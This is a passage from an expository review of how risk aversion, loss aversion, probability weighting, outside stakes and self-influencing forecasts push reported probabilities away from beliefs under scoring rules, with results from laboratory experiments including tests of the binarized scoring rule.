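Risk aversion pulls a report toward the safe report, the number that pays the same whether or not the event happens. The safe report is 50% when the rule treats both outcomes alike. If an experimenter adds a bonus that the agent receives only when the event happens, the safe report is no longer 50%, and the pull changes direction for some beliefs.

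The best report also rises with the belief, so risk aversion keeps one person's forecasts in the right order and harms only their calibration. The order can be wrong when a researcher pools people with different risk tolerances. Under the logarithmic rule on the common scale, someone with R = 1 and a belief of 90% reports 71%, while someone with R = 10 and a belief of 80% reports 77%.

Researchers can learn which kind of utility function people have by changing the payments. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that multiplying every payment by the same number leaves reports unchanged if the agent has constant relative risk aversion, meaning that it would give up the same fraction of a payment to avoid a proportional gamble, whatever the payment's size. Under exponential utility, larger payments lead to more shading. In experiments by Jensen and Peterson and by Armantier and Treich, larger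 payments moved reports further from the true probabilities, which is evidence against constant relative risk aversion over the payments themselves. Adding a flat fee has no effect under exponential utility, but it reduces shading if people become less averse to a given gamble as they get richer.

With three or more outcomes, risk aversion brings the ratio of any two reported probabilities closer to 1, but a single probability can move away from the uniform value. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give the example of an agent that assigns 30%, 5% and 65% to three outcomes. Under a logarithmic rule with b = R, it reports about 35%, 14% and 51%, so the first probability moves from below one third to above it.

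As a result, a report can depend on how the question divides the possibilities. An agent that considers three outcomes equally likely reports honestly when asked about all three. If asked only whether the first will occur, it shifts its report from 33% toward 50%. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that this can mislead someone who bases decisions on the reports. Suppose a project succeeds under outcomes 1 and 2 and fails under outcome 3. A forecaster who considers all three equally likely reports a 67% chance of success. One who assigns 68% to outcome 1, nothing to outcome 2 and 32% to outcome 3 is slightly more optimistic, but with b = R would report only 59%. A firm that trusts the reports would rank the two cases in the wrong order.

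### Can risk aversion explain Palfrey and Wang's gap?

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller suggest that risk aversion affected the students in Palfrey and Wang's experiment, who forecast other people's moves in a game. In their interpretation, the students overreacted to recent moves, and shading their reports toward 50% hid part of the overreaction. This may be true of all the groups, but risk aversion can explain why reports were closer to 50% under the logarithmic rule than under the quadratic rule only if it bends logarithmic reports more.

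The following numbers come from applying the formula above to Palfrey and Wang's payments, not from either paper. For a report r, the gap between the two payments, in dollars, was 0.45·logit r under the logarithmic rule and 2r − 1 under the quadratic. These gaps were nearly equal over most of the permitted range. At a report of 70%, the gap was 38 cents under the logarithmic rule and 40 cents under the quadratic. At 80%, it was 62 and 60 cents.

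| Belief | Logarithmic, R = $1 | Quadratic, R = $1 | Logarithmic, R = $0.25 | Quadratic, R = $0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.9% | 56.7% | 53.6% | 53.4% |
| 75% | 68.1% | 67.8% | 59.7% | 59.1% |
| 90% | 82.0% | 82.5% | 68.7% | 68.0% |
| 95% | 88.4% | 89.6% | 74.1% | 73.8% |

A risk tolerance of R = $1 is extreme. Someone with exponential utility and this risk tolerance would refuse any coin toss that could lose them 70 cents, however large the prize. Even this much risk aversion produces almost the same reports under both rules, and for moderate beliefs the quadratic reports are closer to 50%.

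Smaller values of R do not explain the gap either. Since reports had to stay between 10% and 90%, the quadratic report can be at most about 4.5 points further from 50% than the logarithmic one, whatever the belief or the value of R. Students would have to be almost certain of each move and almost infinitely risk-averse to get close to that maximum. The measured gap in mean distance from 50% was 6.2 points. If the two groups had similar beliefs and tastes, risk aversion of this form accounts for very little of that gap, which supports Palfrey and Wang's own doubts.

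Risk aversion better explains the reports under the linear rule. The best report under Palfrey and Wang's linear payments is 0.5 + (R/2)·logit p, limited to between 10% and 90%. A student with R = $1 and a belief of 60% would report 70%, whereas a student who maximized expected payment would report 90%. This could explain why about a third of the linear group's reports fell between 50% and the limits. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point out that the linear rule elicits honest reports from people with logarithmic utility.

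These calculations don't explain why around 30% of the students' reports were exactly 50% under every rule. With a smooth utility function and a strictly proper rule, an agent reports 50% only if it believes the probability is 50%.

### Correcting for risk aversion

If the scorer knows the agent's utility function u, the simplest solution is to pay u⁻¹(S), the amount whose utility equals the score S. The agent's expected utility is then an ordinary expected score. Bickel credits this idea to a 1969 paper by Winkler. Liu and Saona show that, for an agent with exponential utility and a known R, a payment rule is proper exactly when exp(−payment/R), treated as a loss, is proper in the ordinary sense. In practice, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller note, measurements of risk aversion are noisy and can vary with a person's mood.

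A single payment rule cannot elicit exact probabilities from agents at every level of risk aversion. Liu and Saona prove this by considering an agent so risk-averse that it looks only at the worst payment each report might bring. For honesty to be optimal at every belief strictly between 0 and 1, all those reports must have the same worst payment. If two reports have their worst payment in the same outcome, they must also pay the same in the other outcome, or everyone would choose the one that pays more. This leaves at most two different pairs of payments. The rule must therefore either give every report the same pair of payments or pay according to whether the report was on the correct side of 50%, in which case reports of 60% and 90% earn the same. Only reports of exactly 0 and 1 allow some freedom. Scorers who want more detail can pay in chances of winning a prize or correct the reports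 afterward.

Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues developed a correction of this kind in *A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians* (2009). They showed people the price of an unnamed stock from January to June of a past year and asked for the probability that the price would be in a marked range on December 31. Each person made 100 such forecasts and was paid under a quadratic rule. Each person then gave probabilities for 20 statements about a roll of two ten-sided dice, such as that the result would be between 1 and 25. The experimenters knew the true probabilities for the dice, so they could see how each person's reports differed from them.

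The experimenter plots each person's dice reports against the true probabilities, then reads the resulting curve backward. If someone reports 70% when the dice give a probability of 80%, the experimenter replaces that person's 70% for a stock with 80%. The experimenter does not have to assume a particular utility function or estimate R. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* extends the approach to theories in which people do not maximize expected utility, for instance because they dislike bets with unknown odds. Because the dice have known odds, the curve corrects the stock forecasts for attitudes to risk but not for a dislike of unknown odds.

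The method also requires a curve with no flat stretches. When Offerman and colleagues tested 93 people on known probabilities, 15.3% of the reports were exactly 50%, though only 5% should have been. If a person reports 50% for every probability from 40% to 60%, a report of 50% on a stock could mean any of them. In 2011 Amit Kothiyal and colleagues proposed adding a fixed bonus to one of the two payments. This moves the safe report away from 50%, and if the bonus is large enough, no report strictly between 0% and 100% is free of risk.

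Offerman and colleagues also paid some groups differently. One group could earn up to €20 for a single statement drawn from the 120. Other groups could earn up to €20 in total for all 120 statements, with no more than 17 cents for each. Under exponential utility, someone with a risk tolerance of €20 who believes 90% should report about 82% when one statement counts and just under 90% when all of them do. Spreading the same budget over many forecasts may therefore remove most of the distortion without any correction.

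Estimating a separate curve for every person takes time. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller propose a shortcut for estimating a group's average belief when researchers know how risk tolerance is distributed in the population but not each person's value. They convert each report back into a belief for every possible risk tolerance and average the results. Their proof that this gives the right answer in large groups treats risk tolerance as unrelated to the report, although their theory says that risk-averse people give less extreme reports. Suppose everyone believes 90%, half the group is risk-neutral, and the other half has R = b under the logarithmic rule. The raw reports average 82.5%, and the shortcut gives 88.4%, which removes most of the error.

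Researchers can test a correction without knowing people's beliefs by checking whether the corrected probabilities add up. Suppose someone believes that two mutually exclusive events each have a 30% chance, so the chance of either happening is 60%. With R = 1 under the quadratic rule on the common scale, this person would report 43% for each event and 53% for either happening. The reports for the separate events add up to 86%, far more than 53%. A correction that works should shrink this gap.

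Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, applied this test to beliefs about a simple two-player game. Correcting for risk aversion made reports under a scoring rule add up better. But when people reported their beliefs without being paid for accuracy, their answers were as accurate and added up as well as those from the five paid methods tested. The paid methods were better only at predicting participants' own choices in the game.

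## Loss aversion, probability weighting and a stake in the outcome

A loss-averse person minds losing a dollar more than they enjoy winning one. This can explain both why people shade their reports toward 50% and why so many of them report exactly 50%. Risk aversion with a smooth utility function explains only the shading.

### Loss aversion

Suppose an agent counts every loss λ times as heavily as an equal gain, and measures gains and losses from 0, the score of a 50–50 report on the common scale. If it reports more than 50%, it gains when the event happens and loses when it does not. An extra point is therefore worth 1 to the agent in the first case and λ in the second, and the odds formula from the previous section becomes

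r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × 1/λ.

If this formula gives a report below 50%, the agent reports 50% instead. Beliefs below 50% follow the same pattern in reverse. With λ = 2.4, a typical estimate for people, a belief of 90% becomes a report of 79%, and every belief between 29% and 71% becomes a report of 50%.

The formula contains nothing specific to the scoring rule, so loss aversion has the same effect under all three rules on the common scale. The effect differs between rules when zero lies elsewhere in their range of payments. The unscaled logarithmic formula from the first section produces only losses, and the unscaled spherical formula produces only gains. Under either, an extra point is worth the same in both outcomes, so the agent reports honestly. The unscaled quadratic formula produces a loss only when the agent assigned a probability below 29% to the outcome that occurred.

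| Belief (λ = 2.4) | Any of the three rules, common scale | Logarithmic or spherical, unscaled | Quadratic, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 56% | 75% | 71% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% | 79% |

Adding a constant to every payment does not change the report of an agent that maximizes its expected score, but it can change a loss-averse agent's report by almost 20 points.

Experimenters seldom let people lose their own money, so with a reference point of zero there would often be no losses at all. Offerman and Palley (2015), in *Lossed in translation*, assume instead that people compare a payment with what they expected to get. The expectation E has to be consistent, meaning that an agent who expects E also values the gamble at E. In the simplest version of their model, this requires

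p(S1 − E) = λ(1 − p)(E − S0)

for a report above 50%. Solving for E gives the expected score of an agent whose odds are p/(1 − p) divided by λ, so the best report is the same as before. Now, however, neither a constant added to the payments nor a change in their scale makes any difference. For an agent with a belief of 70% and λ = 2.4, an honest report under the quadratic rule on the common scale is worth −0.17, a report of 60% is worth −0.05, and a report of 50% is worth 0.

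This model can explain the many reports of exactly 50% in Palfrey and Wang's experiment. It predicts that the same range of beliefs leads to a report of 50% under the logarithmic, quadratic and linear payments. But it also predicts identical reports under the two proper rules, apart from the limits at 10% and 90%, so it cannot explain why the logarithmic reports were closer to 50%.

Offerman and Palley correct for loss aversion by dividing any shortfall from the 50–50 score by a number L. If loss aversion, measured by λ, is the agent's only departure from expected-score maximization, honest reporting is optimal when L = λ. Their full model also includes curved utility and distorted probabilities, and average estimates from earlier studies give L = 3.7. They tested the correction on 183 undergraduates in Amsterdam, who judged the chance that a random whole number from 0 to 100 would fall in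 a given range. Each student made 20 judgments and was paid for one of them, receiving between €3 and €15. A report of 50% guaranteed €12.

| | Ordinary quadratic rule | L = 1.5 | L = 3.7 | L fitted to each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, in points | 12.9 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 9.4 |
| Mean shift toward 50%, in points | 12.0 | 5.7 | −1.0 | 3.9 |
| Share of reports at exactly 50% | 39.8% | 23.5% | 10.1% | 16.0% |
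| The same share when the truth was about 45% or 55% | 62.2% | 39.3% | 22.8% | 24.0% |

Only one report in 20 should have been 50%. The correction with L = 3.7 removed the average shift and most of the excess reports at 50%, which is good evidence that the sure payment attracts people. Fitting L to each person did no better than using 3.7 for everyone, perhaps because the experimenters estimated each person's L from a single choice among 12 coin-flip gambles.

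The corrected rule is not proper for an agent that maximizes its expected payment. Such an agent would report 85% when it believed 60%, and would never report anything between 21% and 79%. Seven of the 50 students with a fitted L chose the gamble that a risk-neutral person would choose. An experimenter can therefore rely on L = 3.7 more for a group's average belief than for any one person's.

### Probability weighting

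People often act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. In theories of choice that allow for this, an agent multiplies utilities by decision weights instead of probabilities. A function W turns the probability of an outcome into its decision weight. W is unrelated to a scoring rule's weight function w.

Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, starts from the previous section's correction for a known utility function, which pays u⁻¹(S). The corrected agent still acts on distorted probabilities. When all payments are positive, it gives the better outcome the weight W₊(its probability) and the worse outcome the remaining weight. It therefore acts like an undistorted agent with a different belief, and a strictly proper rule elicits its decision weights. If the agent considers an event likely, with probability p, it reports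 W₊(p). When all payments are negative, it applies a second function, W₋, to the probability of the worse outcome and reports 1 − W₋(1 − p).

Carvalho uses a formula that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted to people's choices in 1992:

W(x) = x^γ / (x^γ + (1 − x)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. An agent that believes 80% then reports 61% if all payments are positive and 74% if all are negative. The unscaled spherical rule is an example of the first kind and the unscaled logarithmic rule of the second, so two standard rules would elicit reports 13 points apart. Again the cause is the sign of the payments and not the rule's shape. On the common scale, where a report above 50% can bring a gain or a loss, the same estimates imply a report of 70% under all three rules.

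The sign of the payments also determines whether reports cluster at 50%. With positive payments, the agent reports more than 50% only if W₊(p) exceeds 0.5, which requires a belief above about 65%, and it reports 50% for any belief between about 35% and 65%. With negative payments, an agent that believes exactly 50% would rather report 45% or 55%.

An experimenter who knows W can reverse the distortion and turn the report of 61% back into 80%. Carvalho proposes measuring W by asking for reports on events with known odds. One outcome must carry a bonus large enough that it always pays more than the other. Otherwise, which outcome pays more changes when the report crosses 50%. Carvalho did not run an experiment, and the correction depends on the assumed theory of choice. Under a rival theory in the same paper, an agent with a belief of 80% reports 57%.

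### A stake in the event

A farmer who forecasts droughts loses money when one comes. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler pointed out in 1988 that scoring rules rely on forecasters having no such stake, meaning that their wealth, apart from the score, doesn't depend on whether the event happens.

Let Δ be the amount that the agent receives if the event happens, apart from its score. A stake does not affect a risk-neutral agent, because it adds pΔ to the expected payment whatever the report. A risk-averse agent chooses its report so that

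r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(S1(r) + Δ)/u′(S0(r)).

A larger Δ makes an extra dollar less valuable if the event happens, so the agent lowers its report to earn more if the event does not happen. The farmer's Δ is negative, so overstating the chance of drought works as crop insurance.

Armantier and Treich prove that this holds for every proper rule for yes/no events and every risk-averse agent. With a stake, the safe report is the one at which S1 + Δ equals S0, and the agent shades its report toward it. If the stake is too large for any score to offset, the agent understates all beliefs strictly between 0 and 1 when Δ is positive and overstates them all when Δ is negative. A stake can also make a report more accurate. Without one, an agent with a low belief would shade its report up toward 50%, and a positive stake offsets some of this.

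With a stake of 1 on the common scale, the safe report is 33% under the logarithmic rule, 37.5% under the quadratic and 39% under the spherical. With the same stake, an agent with exponential utility, a risk tolerance of 1 and a belief of 50% reports 40%, 42% and 43% under the three rules. The logarithmic rule's payment gap grows slowly near 50%, which is an advantage without a stake, but with one the agent has to move its report further to insure itself. If the stake and the risk tolerance are both 10, the three reports are 29%, 30% and 30%, so the choice of rule hardly matters once the stake is much larger than the score. Armantier and Treich expect such large stakes to be common outside the laboratory.

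Some forecasting systems give forecasters a stake in the outcome by design. In a market scoring rule, which several companies use to run prediction markets, forecasters take turns, and each one receives their own score and pays the previous forecaster's. A forecaster who repeats the previous report neither gains nor loses, whatever the outcome, so risk-averse forecasters move their reports toward the previous one instead of toward 50%.

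### Forecasting with a bet on the side

An agent may also be able to bet on the event it forecasts. Suppose each dollar it bets earns k dollars if the event happens and is gone if it does not. Let u′₁ and u′₀ be the value of an extra dollar in these two cases. If the agent bets some of its money but not all, the best bet satisfies p·k·u′₁ = (1 − p)·u′₀, and the best report satisfies p(1 − r)·u′₁ = (1 − p)r·u′₀. Dividing one equation by the other gives r/(1 − r) = 1/k, or

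r = 1/(1 + k).

The report no longer depends on the belief, because the agent uses the bet to respond to its belief and the report to move money between the two outcomes. Armantier and Treich prove that with an even-money bet (k = 1), the agent reports 50% for a range of beliefs under every proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike at 50%. Below that range, the agent does not bet. Above it, the agent bets everything, and the bet acts like a fixed stake.

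### The experiment in Ouagadougou

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions in 2009 with 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where their budget could fund large incentives. For each of 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, the students chose one of 149 lines in a table. Each line listed one payment if the event happened and another if it did not. The payments came from a quadratic scoring rule, so choosing a line amounted to reporting a probability. One randomly drawn event determined the payment, which was at most 4,000 CFA francs (about $9) in the control group.

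The other six groups had one change each. One group had payments ten times as large, with a maximum slightly above a graduate's average monthly starting salary. Another had the same large payments hypothetically and received a flat fee. Two groups received a bonus if the event happened, 2,000 francs in one group and 8,000 in the other. The last two received 2,000 francs that they could bet on the event, with k = 1 in one group and k = 3 in the other.

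Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to each group's reports. The table shows where the curve crosses the line of honest reports and how steep it is there. A slope of 1 would mean that reports near the crossing rose by one percentage point for each percentage point of true probability. The last column gives the curve's value at a true probability of 90%. All figures are for the simplest events.

| Group | Predicted crossing | Estimated crossing | Slope | Report for a 90% event |
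|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50% | 48% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Tenfold payments | 50% | 50% | 0.29 | 67% |
| Hypothetical payments | none made | 50% | 0.90 | 88% |
| Bonus of 2,000 | 25% | 43% | 0.62 | 79% |
| Bonus of 8,000 | reports always too low | 39% | 0.52 | 74% |
| Bet with k = 1 | 50% | 49% | 0.54 | 78% |
| Bet with k = 3 | 25% | 40% | 0.50 | 73% |

Payment size had the largest effect. Armantier and Treich prove that, under any standard proper rule, larger payments increase shading if relative risk aversion rises with the payment and reduce it if relative risk aversion falls. Paying less therefore doesn't always reduce shading, although it would have here. Exponential utility fits these groups fairly well. With a risk tolerance of about 5,600 francs ($12), it reproduces the control group's slope and implies a slope of 0.22 for tenfold payments, compared with the measured 0.29. In Offerman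 and Palley's model of loss aversion, payment size has no effect, so that model cannot be the whole explanation.

The bonuses lowered reports, but by less than predicted. With the same risk tolerance, the larger bonus should have reduced the report for a 90% event to 64% and the report for an even chance to 25%, but the fitted curve gives 74% and 45%. People apparently took only partial account of the bonus when they chose a line.

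The students who could bet also followed the theory only in part. They bet more on likely events and gave lower reports for them than the control group, and larger bets went with larger distortions. But their reports did not stay constant over any range. On average, they bet only part of the available amount on likely events and still bet something on unlikely ones.

Expected utility also fails to explain why the students' reports depended on how hard the odds were to calculate. Each set of ten events had the same ten probabilities, but some events concerned the sum of the dice, which makes the odds harder to work out. In the control group, the slope was 0.74 for simple events and 0.49 for sums. Armantier and Treich suggest that people dislike hard calculations in the same way they dislike unknown odds. Or the students may have been less sure of the answer and kept their reports near the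 middle. Either way, Offerman and colleagues' dice-based correction will depend on how hard the odds of the dice events are to calculate.

Researchers who ask players to forecast a game they are also playing can remove the stake by scoring the forecast against a different opponent, or by choosing at random whether to pay for the game or the forecast. Armantier and Treich consider such methods promising but mostly unproven. The methods are impractical outside the laboratory if nobody knows what stakes the forecaster has.

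### Forecasts that change the event

A stake in the outcome distorts reports only if the agent is not risk-neutral, but even a risk-neutral agent may misreport if the report can change the probability of the event. For example, a published forecast of a bank run can lead depositors to withdraw their money. John McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that reports have no such influence, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes, and most later work has assumed the same.

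Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write f(r) for the probability that the agent assigns to the event once it has reported r. A report is honest if f(r) = r, which they call a fixed point. Raising the report slightly has two effects on the expected score. It changes the payments, which is worth w(r)(f(r) − r). It also changes the probability of the event by f′(r), and this is worth f′(r)G′(r), because G′(r) is the gap between the two payments. At the best report strictly between 0 and 1 the two effects cancel, so

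r − f(r) = f′(r) × G′(r)/w(r).

This has the same form as the first section's r = p + k/w(r), except that k, which was an outside influence there, now comes from the scoring rule itself. An agent that has reported 80% earns more if the event happens than if it doesn't, so it benefits if its report makes the event more likely. Larger payments do not reduce the resulting distortion, because they multiply G′ and w by the same factor, but changing the rule's shape can change the ratio G′/w and therefore the distortion.

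| Report | G′/w, logarithmic | G′/w, quadratic | G′/w, spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

Suppose the honest report is 70%, and each point the agent adds to it raises the event's probability by 0.2 points. The agent's best report is then 75% under the logarithmic rule, 77% under the quadratic rule and 80% under the spherical rule, but the event's actual probability rises only to between 71% and 72%. The logarithmic rule keeps the report clearly closer to the actual probability than the other two do, especially for confident forecasts.

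Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there are cases in which the only fixed point is not the best report. When f varies smoothly and at random, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the scale. With more than two outcomes, the error is at most the strength of the influence times the gradient of G, divided by the curvature of G. In their simulations of the quadratic rule with five outcomes and 948 random patterns of influence, the average Euclidean distance between the reported and resulting probabilities was 0.10.

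For yes/no events, a scorer can make the error as small as they like by choosing G(r) = e^(Kr) with a large enough K, because G′/w then equals 1/K everywhere. With the influence in the example above, K = 20 keeps the error to one point. But the penalty for a small error is then almost nine million times as large at 90% as at 10%, so an agent with limited effort would have little reason to be careful about low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such small errors has a similar imbalance. With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

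Even an honest agent can have an incentive to steer events. In one example, a bank run has three fixed points (forecasts that are accurate once announced), at 10%, 60% and 90%. Because G, the expected score for an honest report, is convex, an agent that had to choose among them would expect a higher score at 10% or 90% than at 60%. Under a rule that treats both outcomes alike, it would expect the same score at 10% as at 90%, so it would not care whether the bank survived.

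*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper rules can reward an agent for manipulating a yes/no event, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourage this in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing the agent's objective rather than the scoring rule. The agent chooses each report as if the event's probability were fixed at the value its previous report produced, so it never gains from steering the event. Over many repetitions, its reports converge to a fixed point under suitable conditions, and which one they reach depends on where they start.

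## Misreporting that remains when risk attitudes are removed

An agent's attitude to money cannot distort its reports if every report leads to one of the same two amounts. The binarized scoring rule relies on this by paying either a fixed prize or nothing, with the score setting the chance of winning. According to Healy's lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, Leonard Savage suggested paying in probabilities in 1971. Hossain and Okui (2013) named the method in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* and extended it from probabilities to other quantities, such as means.

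1. The agent reports r.
2. The experimenter sees whether the event happened and calculates the squared error (y − r)².
3. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1.
4. The agent wins the prize if the squared error is smaller than the random number.

The agent therefore wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. For an agent with belief p, the overall chance of winning is

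1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r = p. The shape of the agent's utility function doesn't matter, because with only two possible payments, a higher chance of the better one always gives a higher expected utility. Loss aversion is irrelevant for the same reason.

The method still requires the agent to combine its uncertainty about the event with the random draw into a single chance of winning. An agent that distorts this overall chance still reports honestly, but one that distorts the probabilities of the event and the draw separately may not. Hossain and Okui also note that the method fails if the agent has a stake in the event.

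### Better than the quadratic rule, but not honest

In 1999 Reinhard Selten and two colleagues gave reason to doubt that the method would work in practice. They found that people paid in chances of winning behaved less like risk-neutral agents than people paid in money. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009), the working paper behind the 2013 article, describes a test with 153 students at Hokkaido University. The students reported the chance of drawing a ball of a certain color from an urn whose contents they knew, once under the quadratic rule and once under its binarized version.

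The mean squared error was 106 under the binarized rule and 170 under the quadratic rule (p = 0.044). Taking square roots gives typical errors of 10.3 and 13.0 percentage points, a difference of less than three. Hossain and Okui describe the improvement as eight percentage points, which is the square root of the difference between the two squared errors. When the true probability rose by one point, reports rose by 0.92 points under the binarized rule and 0.84 under the quadratic rule. As theory predicts, more risk-averse students shaded their reports more under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized one. Even so, a statistical test rejected honest reporting under both rules.

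Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, point out that the published analysis dropped errors of more than 20 points unless the report lay between the true probability and 50%. It therefore kept some large errors toward the center while discarding equally large ones in the other direction. In their own experiment in Melbourne, they kept all the data and assigned each rule to a separate group of 60 students. For events with probabilities of 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%, risk-averse students were off by 9 points on average under the binarized rule and by 15 under the quadratic rule. Other students' errors did not differ significantly between the rules.

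The binarized rule seems to remove most of the distortion that comes from risk aversion, but something else still kept reports too close to 50% in the Melbourne experiment. Honest reports would have been 32.5 percentage points from 50% on average. Under the binarized rule, the average was 25 points for risk-averse students, 23 for risk-neutral ones and 21 for risk-loving ones.

### The urn experiment in Pittsburgh

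Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, looked for the cause by varying what people knew about the payments. A computer chose a red or a blue urn. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw the chance that it would choose red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and reported that chance on a slider. The binarized rule set their chance of winning $8. Every student read that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of the prize.

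The last column of this table combines the two winning chances for a student who knows that red has an 80% chance.

| Report for red | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

About 60 students took part in each of five treatments, and each student made ten such reports.

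- **Full information.** As students moved the slider, the screen showed the winning chances for red and for blue. After each round they also saw the chance that they had earned.
- **Calculator.** Students had the same information and a tool that worked out the overall chance.
- **No information.** Students knew about the $8 and the advice to be accurate, but saw no winning chances.
- **Gradual feedback.** Students began without numbers and saw the chance they had earned after each round.
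- **Description.** Students read how the prize draw worked but saw no winning chances.

Danz and colleagues call a report false if it differs from the stated chance. The last three columns divide the false reports by direction and cover only stated chances other than 50%.

| Treatment | False reports, all | Stated chance 50% | Other stated chances | Toward 50% | Toward the nearer end | Past 50% |
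|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% | 7.2% |
| Calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| No information | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Feedback, rounds 1–2 | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% | 1.5% |
| Feedback, rounds 9–10 | 34.1% | 25.5% | 40.5% | 8.7% | 27.5% | 4.3% |
| Description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% | 3.8% |

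Showing students the winning chances nearly doubled the share of false reports. Most of the increase came from reports that moved toward 50%, which were almost five times as common with full information as with none. With full information, errors averaged 17 points, and only 15% of students reported the stated chance every time, compared with 50% of those who saw no numbers. Students' attitudes to risk did not predict their false reports.

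In the feedback treatment, false reports became more common as students learned about the payments, but most of the increase was toward the nearer end of the scale, not toward 50%. This result confirms this account's claim that information about the payments can make reports less honest, but it is weak evidence for a pull to the center.

After the first report, students drew balls from the chosen urn and updated their estimates. Showing the winning chances affected these harder judgments in the same direction, but less strongly. With full information, 11.6% of estimates were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% without it.

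### Why the payment table pulled reports to the center

Confusion about the task explains some of the false reports. For stated chances other than 50%, 20.3% of reports were false even among students who saw no numbers about the payments, which is 38% of the rate with full information. Danz and colleagues attribute the other 62% to the payments.

Some students may have failed to combine the two winning chances. Someone who gave red and blue equal weight, despite knowing that red had an 80% chance, would prefer to report 50%, because that report gives the two winning chances their highest sum. Someone who gave red a weight between 50% and 80% would report that weight. The calculator combines the chances for the student, and it cut the false-report rate from 52.8% to 39.8%, a reduction of about a quarter that was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). Students who did well on a test of careful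 reasoning benefited most, so others may not have understood the calculator. A quarter is therefore a rough estimate of the share of false reports that came from failing to combine the chances, and it may be too low.

The remaining 37% may come partly from hedging, or wanting a good chance of winning whichever urn the computer chose. Lowering a report from 80% to 70% reduces the chance of winning by five percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue. One student explained that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize anyway.

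This kind of hedging resembles risk aversion, but over chances of winning instead of money. Suppose an agent values a winning chance s at v(s), where v rises more slowly as s grows, and averages these values over the two urns. The odds formula for risk aversion then applies with v in place of u, the utility of money. Binarizing the rule makes the curvature of u irrelevant, but the curvature of v still affects reports. This may be why students' choices between money gambles did not predict their false reports.

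The penalty for shading is also small, as it is under any smooth proper rule when the report is close to the best one. In the example, reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth eight cents. The penalty was the same in every treatment, so it cannot by itself explain why showing the numbers increased false reports, but it does mean that participants lost little by hedging or doing the arithmetic carelessly.

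To test the payments alone, Danz and colleagues offered 162 people a choice among 11 pairs of lottery tickets with the same winning chances as the binarized rule. Each pair had a red ticket and a blue ticket, and people knew the chance that the red one would count. The experimenters didn't ask for a probability or say which pair was best. Most people did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, 50.6% of people chose a pair closer to the center than the best one, and 19.8% chose one closer to the nearer end. When it had a 30% chance, the figures were 38.3% and 18.5%.

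This result shows that confusion about how to report a probability is not the only cause of misreporting. It cannot distinguish hedging from a failure to combine the chances, since both lead people to choose pairs with similar winning chances. It also fits Seghers and colleagues' finding that most participants did not consistently choose the bet with the highest expected payment.

The problem also occurs with the ordinary, non-binarized quadratic rule. In an online check, showing the payments raised the false-report rate from 25.6% to 39.2%. Risk aversion could in theory explain this increase, but students' risk attitudes again did not predict who misreported.

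### A changed conclusion about gender and competition

Shading can also mislead researchers who use reported beliefs to explain behavior. In a 2007 experiment by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund, men entered a tournament more often than women who performed equally well, partly because the men were more confident. Danz and colleagues repeated it online with 142 students, who added two-digit numbers and then chose between a fixed payment per correct answer and a four-person tournament. Afterward the students estimated their chances of finishing in each place under a binarized rule with a $4 prize.

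Among students who did not see the winning chances, women rated their chance of coming first 14.8 points lower than men did, after accounting for performance. Among students who saw them, the gap was 3.8 points and not statistically significant. Accounting for these beliefs reduced the gender gap in tournament entry from 25.8 to 14.6 points in the first group, but in the second group the gap went from 35.7 to 38.2 points. A researcher with only the second group's data would conclude that confidence did not explain why men competed more.

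The direction of the change fits a pull to the center, because men's reports were further from an equal chance of each rank and so had more room to move. But the groups were small, and the 11-point difference between the two confidence gaps is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

### Other tests of the binarized rule

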